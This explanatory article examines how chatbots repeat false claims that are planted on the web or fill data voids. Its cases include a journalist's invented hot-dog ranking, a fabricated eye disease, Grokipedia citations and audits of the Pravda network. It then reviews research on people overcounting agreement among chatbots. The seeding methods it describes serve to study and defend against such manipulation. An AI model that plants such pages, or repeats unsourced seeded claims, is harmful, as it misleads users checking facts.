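In 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, and put himself first. The page cited a South Dakota contest that he had made up. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that both ChatGPT and Google were repeating his claims within 24 hours, but he does not say how often they did so.

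Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed almost no searches for this subject, which made it easy for one page to dominate. Germain also invented some traffic police officers with a talent for hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI Overview named two of them as if they were real.

Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. Another journalist then published a rival page ranking herself first, but the chatbot she tried still named Germain. He suggests his claim had an advantage because it was by then on several pages, including the BBC article in which he said it was false. If he is right, even a correction can help a false claim rank higher in a void.

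#### A disease that doesn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian Magazine, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review) about it in early 2024. The team attributed the preprints to a university that doesn't exist, thanked the crew of the Starship Enterprise in them, and stated in one that the whole paper was made up.

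In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the researcher describes listing symptoms such as pink eyelids to chatbots. They first suggested real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, the made-up disease, only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen. Several popular chatbots treated the disease as real, but the interview doesn't give the number of answers that did.

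*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers later cited the preprints in a since-retracted paper in the medical journal Cureus. Osmanovic Thunström says that the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real. Anyone who checked a chatbot's answer at that point could have found blog posts, preprints and a peer-reviewed article that agreed with it, all based solely on her invention.

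She designed the test to show how a claim gets into training data, but a chatbot with web search could also have found the pages directly. Her account doesn't separate the two routes, so it doesn't show whether a user could avoid the problem by switching search off.

#### Citations of Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by AI, in October 2025. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited it nine times in a test of more than a dozen questions, and that Anthropic's Claude had cited it too. The citations appeared on fairly obscure subjects, such as the pay of an Iranian paramilitary force, but not when the newspaper asked about well-known falsehoods. OpenAI replied that its search draws on a broad range of public sources.

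The newspaper chose the questions, so the nine citations don't show how often users would see Grokipedia cited. But xAI adapted many of Grokipedia's early articles from Wikipedia, so a chatbot that cites Grokipedia and another that cites Wikipedia may be using the same text. And if Grok wrote the Grokipedia article that another chatbot cites, that chatbot's answer and Grok's own may both come from Grok.

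### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known evidence that chatbots repeat planted claims is a March 2025 NewsGuard audit by Sadeghi and Blachez, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. It tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the audit used 15 false stories. The chatbots repeated them in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%.

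Shumlianskyi (2025) reports in *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* that all ten chatbots repeated at least one Pravda story, and seven cited Pravda articles directly. One story was that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. Six of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact, so someone who asked all ten and went with the majority would have believed it.

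In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, running each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Most of those 34 rejected the claim or called it unverified, but about a third of the answers that didn't support it presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

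Five of the questions came from NewsGuard. Another five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites, for example by asking whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The remaining three were about widely reported claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. All 34 links to Pravda appeared in answers to the first ten questions, which were more specific. Alyukov and colleagues therefore argue that chatbots cite the network because there is little else to find on those subjects, not because the network has manipulated them.

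They add that the network mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media cover it, whereas a campaign aimed at data voids would focus on obscure subjects. They also object that NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get past chatbots' safeguards, did not publish all of them, and counted claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. The published breakdown has a separate category for debunked claims, but outsiders can't check how NewsGuard used it without the questions and the rules for sorting answers.

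Links to Pravda explain only some of the false answers that Alyukov and colleagues found. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to Pravda. Only four of the 21 used a Pravda link to support the false claim. The other 17 may have come from other pages, from training or from guessing. Alyukov and colleagues consider guessing unlikely, partly because several chatbots gave false answers to the same questions. But models often make the same errors without reading the same page, and all wrong answers to a yes/no question match.

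Seeding and data voids can both be part of the explanation, since seeding should work best where there is little else to read. Riddle Russia argues that the two sets of findings are compatible, and NewsGuard's own co-chief executive had blamed data voids before the Pravda audit (Crovitz, in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*). How often chatbots repeat the claims and whether the network's efforts make much difference are still in dispute. A user comparing answers faces the same problem whether or not someone filled the void deliberately.

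*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a data void filled with a made-up story. Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike in Ukraine. Almost nothing else about a person of that name existed online, and several chatbots repeated the story. The Danish military told NewsGuard that it had no such instructor.

When NewsGuard tested the chatbots again in May 2025, some had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated false Russian claims, now with links to other unreliable sites. In an informal test in November, ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected the claims in two of the original questions and linked to fact-checkers, according to an article published by UTS (2025), an Australian university. The test was too small to show a general improvement, and by then many pages had debunked those particular stories.

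### How often users meet a false page

All these tests start with a false claim and ask chatbots about it, so they show that chatbots can repeat false claims, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. That also depends on how often people ask about such claims. If one question in 1,000 concerned a claim like those in NewsGuard's audit, a repetition rate of 33.5% would produce a false answer about once in 3,000 questions. Companies don't publish enough data on what people ask to estimate the real share.

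The testers also differed in how hard they tried to get false answers. NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues presented the chatbots with specific falsehoods. Germain chose a subject that only he had written about, and Osmanovic Thunström kept ruling out real diagnoses until a chatbot suggested the invented one. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that users are unlikely to encounter this sort of disinformation under normal conditions.

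But people who check a claim aren't a random sample of users. Someone who has just seen a post about a dead Danish pilot may ask several chatbots about exactly that, in the post's own words. That person's risk is much closer to the rates in the tests than to the average over all questions. The risk is also likely to be higher in smaller languages. Sadeghi reports that testing by the Times of London and a Nordic research group found chatbots especially prone to citing Pravda in languages such as Gaelic, Finnish and Danish, which have fewer reliable pages.

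### Tracing an answer to its source

A user who finds that several chatbots agree can do three things to find out whether one page is behind the agreement.

A user can trace a claim to its origin by opening the pages that each chatbot cites, checking that they contain the claim, and looking for where those pages got it. Shared wording, or the same unusual name or odd figure, suggests copying. The search can stop at a source with its own evidence, such as an official document, a study's data or a named witness. For labetalol, that source is the package leaflet or the medicines regulator's record of it.

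Three chatbots that all take a drug's dose from its leaflet are right to do so, but the user should trust the answer because of the leaflet, not because three chatbots agree. Tracing a claim to its origin can't show that the origin is correct, and the oldest page a user can find may itself be a copy. Tracing also fails if the page that influenced the model is missing from the links. If the links lead only to an anonymous page or back to each other, the user has found no evidence for the claim, but the claim may still be true.

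A user can check whether an answer depends on web search by asking the same question in two new chats, one with search on and one with it off. If the chatbot gives a dose, for example, only when it can search, the answer depends on the pages it found. If it gives the same dose both times, those pages are probably not the only reason for it, though the model may have learned the dose from the same pages during training, as may have happened with bixonimania. If the answers differ, either may be wrong, and on recent events the one given without search may be out of date.

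Comparing a chatbot's answers with search on and off is most useful on obscure topics, where an answer is more likely to depend on what the search finds. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rank products and services from a set of web extracts, then shuffled the extracts. The shuffling moved well-known names by an average of 2.3 places in the ranking and obscure ones by 4.2. The model seems to rely more on its training for popular subjects, so switching search off may change its answers little, whether the pages are right or wrong.

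Not every product has a switch for search, and an answer without links may still come from a search. A chatbot with web access also doesn't always search. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had web access but gave no links for most questions of some types until the prompt explicitly asked it to search. A user who wants to compare answers with and without search should therefore look for signs in the product that a search took place.

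If two chatbots cite the same page, the user can ask each one again, telling it to leave out that site and any page that relies on it, or to use only a named kind of source, such as medicines regulators. If the claim no longer appears, it probably depended on the shared page. If the chatbots still make the claim and link to separate evidence, their agreement is stronger evidence than before.

If a chatbot is told not to use a page and still repeats the claim with a link to another ordinary website, the new page may be a copy too. In NewsGuard's second test of the Pravda claims, some chatbots dropped the network's sites but found the same claims elsewhere. A chatbot may also ignore the instruction, or stop linking to the original page but still repeat what it learned from it in training. The only way to tell whether the new source independently supports the claim is to open it and look for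 its evidence.

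## How people count agreeing chatbots

Tracing three chatbots' matching answers to one web page helps a user only if they then count the answers as one piece of evidence. Counting them as three is called correlation neglect. Most research on this mistake concerns human sources, such as experts and journalists. In these experiments, people often gave a repeated source nearly as much weight as several separate ones, even after noticing the repetition. Experiments with AI advisers are newer and less conclusive.

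### One expert in four articles

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, had 240 US adults read invented news articles about the Japanese economy. One group read four articles predicting growth and one predicting the opposite, each citing a different expert. A second group also read five articles, but the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

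If people count experts, the second group's ratings should have matched the third group's, because both groups had heard from one expert on each side. If people count articles, its ratings should have matched the first group's. The second group's average rating was 13 points above the third group's and only 2 points below the first group's.

Yousif and colleagues ran four more experiments of the same kind. The table shows how much higher the ratings were than in the group that read one text on each side.

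| Experiment | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| Japan again, with participants naming the sources before rating | +14 | +11 |
| Japan again, only people who had said different sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
| News articles about a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

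Journalists might check an expert before citing one, so the second experiment used essays by students, who can't verify a claim about tax policy. All the essays in favour of the tax also contained the same six facts, so reading four of them gave no more information than reading one.

People had noticed the repetition. In every experiment, when shown a longer list of names, they identified the ones they had read at a rate well above chance. In the fourth, they first said whether articles are generally more believable when each cites its own source or when all cite the same one. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference and 16% preferred the single source. Even those who chose separate sources rated the repeated expert's forecast 14 points higher than people who had read one article on each side did.

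The differences between the two columns in the first four rows are not statistically significant, but they are all in the same direction, so people may discount a repeated source slightly. In the third experiment, Yousif and colleagues did find a discount after removing the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings, and they found it again when they repeated the experiment.

Some of the extra confidence may also be reasonable. Lackey argued that a student's choice of which classmate to copy from can itself be evidence. Yousif and colleagues accept that participants might have thought the students all cited one source because it was the most persuasive. That could justify some increase in confidence, but it is hard to see why it should be almost as large as the increase from four separate sources.

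### Double-counting when accuracy pays

People who rate an invented article lose nothing by being wrong. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid people for accurate estimates. The reports were numbers, so the right way to combine them was known exactly.

In one version, four computers each draw a random number around a true value that the participant has to estimate. The participant sees the first number, 810, directly. Three intermediaries each average one of the other numbers with 810 and report the result. The participant sees 810, −6, 355.5 and 609.5, and knows how the reports came about.

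The report of −6 must be the average of 810 and −822, so the participant can recover −822 by doubling the report and subtracting 810. The four original numbers are 810, −822, −99 and 409, which average 74.5. Averaging the four reports gives 442 instead, because 810 is included in all of them and receives 62.5% of the weight rather than 25%. The median estimate was 208.5, compared with 75 in a control group that saw the four original numbers.

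Enke and Zimmermann scored each estimate from 0 (all duplication removed) to 1 (every report treated as separate evidence). In their main experiment, the median score was 0.68, compared with 0.05 in the control group. Tripling the payments left it almost unchanged at 0.65, and people did no better in later rounds than in earlier ones. The mistake also persisted in a market, where participants traded an asset whose value they had to estimate in the same way and the median score was 0.69.

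People differed widely, which the median doesn't show. Enke and Zimmermann used a statistical model to sort the 94 participants into types. With two types, about 17% of participants removed nearly all the duplication, with a typical score of 0.06, while the other 83% had a typical score of 0.79. With three types, 14% were nearly perfect, 69% scored about 0.83 and the remaining 17% were erratic.

Most participants could do the arithmetic, since the median score in a simpler version of the task was 0. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people err because they approach a moderately complex problem in the wrong way. They also report that drawing attention to the overlap and to the original numbers had large effects.

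Later studies suggest that people make this mistake in other tasks too. In *Belief formation under signal correlation*, Hossain and Okui (2024) found that participants consistently neglected correlation. Participants also misjudged how much the signals varied, and the two mistakes together led them to overvalue strongly correlated signals.

In *Correlation Neglect on Social Media*, Huang, Jiang and Lu (2025) tested this on the Chinese social network Weibo by exposing college students to redundant negative posts about civil service jobs. These students viewed the jobs 0.16 standard deviations more negatively than a control group did and were 11% less likely to register for the civil service exams.

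### When people notice the overlap

In the bear experiment, people almost completely discounted repeated reports from the same source. The articles reported what high school pupils said about whether a bear had been on campus. Four articles quoting four different pupils raised confidence by 23 points, but four quoting the same pupil raised it by only 4.

Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for matters that are hard to know. Anyone can see a bear, so it is obvious that several newspapers quoting the same witness add nothing to her account. An economic forecast depends on inference from data, and readers may be less sure what a second expert adds. They have some reason for doubt, since economists often work from the same figures, which probably makes four economists less independent than four pupils looking out of different windows.

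The number of repetitions matters too. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people a mock social media feed about genetically modified crops. It began with one post for the crops and one against, followed by three batches of three posts in favour. For one group, each post cited a different expert, while for the other, the favourable posts each came from a different news outlet but all cited the same expert. People rated their confidence after the opening pair and after each batch.

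The first batch raised confidence by a similar amount in both groups. After that, confidence kept rising in the group that saw new experts and stayed level in the group that saw the same one. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, had the same result. People can therefore tell new experts from a repeated one, but the effect appeared only after more than four favourable posts. The group with one expert also kept the confidence it had gained from the first batch, although those posts had added no new expert.

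The result may somewhat overstate how well people account for repetition. Connor Desai and colleagues left out participants in the one-expert group who remembered seeing more than two experts in all, so the comparison covers mainly people who had noticed the repetition. Both experiments also used a single topic on which few people have strong views.

Earlier studies summarised in the same paper are consistent with this. In one, different experts persuaded people more than one expert cited repeatedly, but only when the researchers strongly emphasised that the sources were independent. In another, only 23% of participants consistently preferred agreement among different experts. One reason, based on people's written explanations, is that many took the frequent mention of one expert as a sign that this expert was especially credible.

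People comparing chatbots have few of these advantages. Most would stop after two to four answers, and at about that number the groups in the mock feed still gave similar ratings. The answers come under different brand names, with no expert's name repeated across them, and users can't see any training text the chatbots share. In all the experiments with human sources, participants had the information they needed to detect the overlap on the screen. Chatbot users usually have to look for it, so they may well discount agreement even less than those participants did.

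It is also harder to know how much to discount agreement among chatbots than repeated citations of one expert. If the same expert is cited four times, the three extra citations should count for almost nothing. Chatbots from different companies are only partly dependent on one another, so their agreement deserves some weight. A user who has learned that chatbots share training data could wrongly ignore their agreement altogether.

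### Too much agreement

Sometimes an extra matching report should lower confidence, as in the trap questions and biased police line-ups discussed earlier. In *Too Good to Be True*, Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026) tested how people handle such cases. Their experiment is separate from the 2016 paper of the same name by Gunn and colleagues.

Fake customer reviews are one of their examples. Genuine reviews of a good product normally include a few complaints, but reviews that the seller has bought may all be glowing. A perfect record can therefore be worse evidence than a nearly perfect one. In the experiment, whether the signals were correlated depended on the hidden fact that participants had to judge, so they had to consider how a one-sided set of signals might have arisen.

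Participants generally did badly. As game theory predicts, people were more honest with one another in groups with differing members than in a comparison where the signals were independent, but this did not make group decisions much more accurate than individual ones. The experiment did not involve chatbots, but it suggests that discussing five identical chatbot answers with friends may not reveal that the agreement is suspicious.

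### Panels of AI advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a person consulting several chatbots. Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 people in Japan through a crowdsourcing site and asked each to make predictions about 50 cases of a single kind. Some predicted whether a person in US census data from the 1990s earned more than $50,000, some whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and some whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again.

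For each case, participants made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final prediction. Their first predictions were right 64% of the time on average.

The advisers were decision trees, not chatbots. A decision tree is a simple program that makes predictions using a series of yes/no tests, such as whether a person is married or works more than 40 hours a week. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction based on the three features that most influenced that prediction. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees that were each right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. All the trees for a task were trained on the same 500 cases, but participants saw them as independent advisers.

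Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. On income, average accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. On dating, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. There was no significant difference on reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. The gains also look modest because a participant on the dating task who had copied any single adviser every time would have been right in 70% of cases.

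Whether a panel was unanimous strongly affected how far people followed it. The table shows cases in the three-adviser groups where a participant's first prediction differed from the panel's majority.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the panel's answer, unanimous panel | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Switched to the majority's answer, split panel | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Kept their own right answer, unanimous panel | 21% | 42% | 32% |
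| Kept their own right answer, split panel | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Right in the end, unanimous panel | 57% | 53% | 57% |
| Right in the end, split panel | 51% | 47% | 48% |

On the income task, people who disagreed with the panel switched 84% of the time when it was unanimous and 44% when it was split. Much of that extra switching was useful. When the panel was right and they were wrong, people switched 90% of the time if it was unanimous and 46% if it was split. But when they were right and the panel was wrong, they kept their own answer only 21% of the time against a unanimous panel, compared with 60% against a split one. This overreliance cancelled much of the benefit, so people ended up right only 6 to 9 percentage points more often with unanimous panels than with split ones.

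These figures leave out the cases where the participant agreed with the panel from the start, many of which were probably easy. Across all cases, a unanimous panel was more accurate than the participants, so following it usually made sense. But the cases where a person has reason to disagree with a unanimous panel are harder, and the panel's overall record is a poor guide to its accuracy on them.

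A single dissenter in a panel of five made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer on two of three tasks. On reoffending, people who disagreed with the majority switched 67% of the time when all five advisers agreed, 38% when one dissented and 21% when two did. On dating, the rates were 65%, 42% and 28%. On income, one dissenter reduced switching only from 88% to 74%, not a significant change, but two reduced it to 30%. Advice improved accuracy on all three tasks when the panel split four to one, but on none when it split three to two.

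Tsuchiya and Baba also found that confidence rose after unanimous advice on every task. It fell on every task after split advice from three advisers, even though accuracy improved.

People seem to have responded to unanimity more than to the number of advisers. They switched to the answer of a unanimous panel of five 88% of the time on income and 65% on dating, compared with 84% and 63% for a panel of three. The gap was larger only on reoffending, at 67% and 56%. If the advisers had been independent, three matching answers would have been right 93% of the time on a question with even odds, and five 99% of the time. Since the trees shared their training cases, the real difference was probably smaller, and participants may have been roughly right, by accident, to give extra advisers little weight.

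People were more cautious about split panels. On every task, they switched to the majority answer of a split panel of three less often than to a single adviser's answer, for example 44% compared with 54% on income. If all the advisers are independent and equally accurate, a two-to-one majority is worth exactly as much as a single adviser, because the dissenter cancels one of the two. The comparison is only rough because the split panels and single advisers were shown to different groups of people.

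One participant, who had five advisers on the reoffending task, wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it." Others mentioned feeling pressure to go along. Tsuchiya and Baba then gave the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone. On average, this had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people switched.

The experiment shows that people treat agreement among AI advisers as evidence, but it doesn't measure correlation neglect. That would require comparing advisers that people knew to be independent with advisers they knew to be related. The participants also had a profile in front of them and could form their own view. Someone asking about the starting dose of labetalol may have no view of their own, and might follow a unanimous panel even more readily.

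### Opening a second AI source

In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. They could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened, so the researchers could see who consulted another chatbot or an AI summary in a search engine.

When the first chatbot was right, people who opened more AI pages were more likely to choose the right answer, with about 70% higher odds for each standard deviation increase in the number of pages. When the first chatbot was wrong, the same increase went with about 12% higher odds, which is indistinguishable from zero. The number of ordinary web pages people opened did not predict accuracy in either case.

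One would expect this if the other AI sources often shared the first one's mistakes, because they would confirm its right answers and fail to correct its wrong ones. Shared mistakes are plausible because the researchers chose or wrote the questions to confuse chatbots. One question asks which country has the most forest per person, and chatbots sometimes name French Guiana, which is a French territory rather than a country. But the study did not record what the other AI sources answered, so some may have given the right answer and failed to persuade the user. The difference between the two estimates could also be due to chance.

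The researchers suggest checking other AI tools to reduce reliance on a single chatbot, but their own analysis gives a reason for caution. People who generally opened more AI pages were more accurate overall, but individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they opened more AI pages than usual. If the second source itself had helped, accuracy should have been somewhat higher on those questions. People who consult several chatbots may simply be more careful or better at judging answers.

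People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open another AI source or an ordinary web page, but more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. They were also less likely to be right when the chatbot was wrong, so the people with the most to gain from a second opinion were the least likely to seek one.

Participants were also more likely to agree with the first chatbot's wrong answers when it used emojis and friendly phrases than when its tone was neutral. Few mentioned the tone when they explained their choices, so a user weighing two conflicting answers might favour the friendlier one without realising it.

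### When the AI repeats what the user already knows

Users can also double-count evidence they share with a single chatbot. Someone who has read a health website and then asks a chatbot that relies on the same site may take its answer as confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when such double-counting makes a person's estimates worse than having no help.

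In the model, a user estimates a number, such as next year's sales. The user has a rough initial expectation and knows some of the relevant facts, each a noisy indication of the answer. The AI has its own facts and reports one estimate based on them. The overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's facts that the user already knows. A user with correlation neglect understands how accurate the AI is but combines its estimate with their own as if λ were zero.

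The model measures mistakes by the expected squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. Let p be the strength of the initial expectation, expressed as the number of facts it is worth, u the number of facts the user knows and a the number the AI uses. In suitable units, the user's error without help is

1 / (p + u).

With the AI's help, and with the overlap ignored, it becomes

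1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + u + a.

The first part is what the error would be if all the AI's facts were new. The second is the penalty for overlap.

Suppose that the initial expectation is worth ten facts, the user knows ten facts, and the AI uses five, four of which the user already knows, so the overlap is 0.8. Alone, the user has an error of 1/20, or 0.050. With the AI's help, the error rises to 1/25 + 8/625, or about 0.053, because the four shared facts count twice and outweigh the six that only the user knows. A user who allowed for the overlap would have an error of about 0.049, slightly lower than without help.

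Amin and colleagues prove a simple rule for when help does harm. If less than half of what the AI uses is already known to the user, its help always reduces the error, even for a user who ignores the overlap. If more than half is, help reduces the error only when

a > (p + u)(2λ − 1).

In the example, the AI would need to use more than 12 facts at the same overlap before it helped. By then it would be using more facts than the user, and its own estimate would be more accurate than the user's combination of the two estimates. Once the overlap here exceeds 0.75, the combination can't beat both the user alone and the AI alone, however capable the AI is.

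The model is purely theoretical, and a real user would find it hard to estimate the overlap. It also includes only one AI, so it doesn't directly describe agreement among chatbots. It may still apply to a user who asks a second chatbot after reading the first one's answer, since the first answer is part of what the user knows. A weak second chatbot that mostly repeats the first could make the user give too little weight to other evidence, such as a doctor's instructions or the text on the packet.

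A user with no other evidence risks overconfidence instead. If three chatbots all say that 100 mg is the usual starting dose, that dose looks most likely whether the user counts them as three independent sources or as one. But counting them as three makes the user more certain, and so less likely to look further. In the earlier example of three chatbots that are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, a user who ignored their shared errors would expect a unanimous answer to be wrong about once in 65 times. With the error correlation that Liu measured, it would be wrong about once in nine.

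### Telling people that chatbots share training data

Participants in these experiments were never told that agreeing chatbots share training data, so the results don't show how such a warning would affect trust in matching answers. The studies of human sources give some indication, but their findings are mixed.

A general reminder, such as a note under a chatbot's answer saying that models often learn from similar text, might do little. In experiments by Yousif and colleagues, people who had just said that separate sources were more believable still put considerable trust in the repeated one, and people who named the sources before giving a rating discounted the repetition only partly, if at all. The note would be vaguer than either of these prompts.

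A specific explanation might work better. Enke and Zimmermann's participants did much better when something drew their attention to the original numbers, and readers of the bear story could easily see that there was only one witness. The nearest equivalent for chatbots would be a note that all three answers rely on the same web page, with a link to it. Overlap in training data is harder to show this way, because usually nobody can point to the passage behind an answer.

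A direct test could show two groups the same three matching answers and a third group only one answer. The first group would learn that the models come from unrelated developers and make mostly different mistakes, and the second that the models share much of their training data and often make the same mistakes. To find out whether people discount the agreement by the right amount, and not just whether they discount it, researchers would also need to measure how often the models are right when they agree.

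## What disagreement between chatbots tells a user

Two chatbots that agree may both be wrong, and the value of their agreement depends on how independent they are, which a user can rarely judge. A contradiction is easier to interpret. If two chatbots give different figures for the usual starting dose of labetalol, at least one is wrong, regardless of what they learned from or which pages they read.

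### What follows from a contradiction

The chatbots' accuracy determines how much a contradiction should lower a user's confidence. Suppose two independent chatbots are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions. When they contradict each other, each is right half the time, so a user's confidence in the first answer should fall from 80% to 50%. If the questions have many possible answers and the chatbots never give the same wrong one, each chatbot is right in 44% of the contradictions, and both are wrong in 11%.

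An objection from a much weaker chatbot counts for less. If a chatbot that is right 90% of the time contradicts one that is right 60% of the time, the stronger one is still right in 86% of cases.

Contradictions also set a minimum error rate, even without an answer key. If two chatbots contradict each other on 20% of questions, their error rates must add up to at least 20%, so they average at least 10%. Agreement doesn't set a maximum, since two chatbots that always agree could both be wrong every time.

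### Contradictions that are only apparent

All this assumes that the chatbots answered the same question and that it has one right answer. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) mention that ChatGPT sometimes said Japan and sometimes Hong Kong when asked which country has the highest life expectancy. They give Hong Kong as the right answer for 2023. But Hong Kong is a territory of China, so an answer that leaves it out may reflect a stricter reading of "country". Life expectancy figures also change from year to year, so an answer based on older data may have been right at the time.

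A user can avoid many such contradictions by stating the date and the exact meaning in the question. Jordanov (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describes how the fact-checking platform Lenz does this with claims its users submit. One user wrote that "Canadian authorities are throwing Christians in jail for quoting the Bible". Lenz reworded this as a neutral statement that, as of 4 April 2026, Canadian authorities had jailed people for publicly quoting the Bible because of their Christian beliefs.

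Rewording a question doesn't help when people disagree about values. Sasahara and colleagues contrast whether two drugs interact, which has a right answer, with whether a policy is fair. Two chatbots can give opposite answers about a tax's fairness without either making a factual mistake. If they also disagree about how much money the tax raises, at least one is wrong about the amount.

### How often models disagree

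*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers to 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions and 448 GPQA questions. Among models that were right more than 60% of the time, any two disagreed on 16% to 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of the GPQA questions. The prompts were fixed and the models did not choose their words at random, so chance variation doesn't explain the differences. The rates are probably lower for newer models that score higher on these tests, because two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on at most 20% of questions.

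The right answer can also lie outside the range of the models' answers. Yang and Wang reanalysed a trial of a literacy programme in US elementary schools. The human graders' original scores for pupils' essays gave an estimated effect of 0.44, while scores from eight models gave estimates ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. The human graders may have made mistakes too, but anyone who treated the models' range as the range of plausible answers would have ruled out the human graders' estimate.

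Exam questions differ from the claims people want to check. Lenz has published two versions of a study in which five models judged claims from its users. The second version, in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026), tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research.

| | First version (May 2026) | Second version (August 2026) |
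|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 997 |
| Possible verdicts | 4 | 5 |
| Models with web search | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claims without a unanimous verdict | 67% | 63% |
| Claims with verdicts two or more steps apart | 34% | 23% |
| Claims that one model called true and another false | 21% | 3% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.639 | 0.77 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The version used here counts "true" versus "false" as a bigger disagreement than "true" versus "mostly true". Krippendorff recommended relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

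The improvement between versions doesn't show that models now agree more, because the second version used different claims and models, added a "mixed" verdict between the extremes, and let the models reason before they answered. In the first version, they could reply only with a label.

Much of the disagreement is mild. In the second version, the verdicts on 40% of claims differed by one step, such as "true" and "mostly true". But on at least 11% of claims, one model chose true or mostly true while another chose false or mostly false. All five models agreed on 54% of the claims that most of them called "true", but on only 5% of those that most called "mostly true". Agreement also depended on which chatbots were compared. Gemini's verdict matched Grok's on 76% of claims but Sonar's on only 49%.

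The models also rated their confidence, and 76% of the ratings were 9 or 10 out of 10. When all five models gave ratings that high, their verdicts were two or more steps apart on only 3% of claims. When at least one model gave a rating of 6 or lower, their verdicts were that far apart on 54% of claims. A single low rating was therefore a useful warning of disagreement. However, Claude gave nearly three-quarters of these low ratings, so the pattern partly reflects how one company's models use the scale.

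Lenz has an interest in these results. Kosta Jordanov is its chief executive, and a fact-checking company benefits if people believe that ordinary chatbots are unreliable at checking facts. But the study doesn't promote Lenz's own verdicts, and it comes with the models' verdicts on every claim, so outsiders can check the counts.

The larger weakness is that nobody has established which verdicts were right. If exactly one label fits each claim, more than a fifth of the models' verdicts must be wrong, even if the most common verdict is always right. But two neighbouring labels may fit some claims equally well. In a separate collection of real claims, human annotators reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.619, so people find these labels hard to apply too. Each model also judged each claim only once, so some of the disagreement may come from verdicts that would have changed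 on a second try.

### Why good advisers often split

Even an excellent panel will often disagree. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often this would happen in an ideal panel, whose members are all equally accurate on yes/no questions and err independently. They count a panel as visibly split if at least two members are on each side, since a lone dissenter may just have made a slip. For K members, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of a visible split is

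1 − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p) − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q).

A panel is visibly split when at least two members are right and at least two are wrong. If 20 members are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at most one is wrong is 0.39, and the chance that at most one is right is practically zero. The panel therefore splits visibly on 61% of questions, yet its majority is right more than 99.999% of the time.

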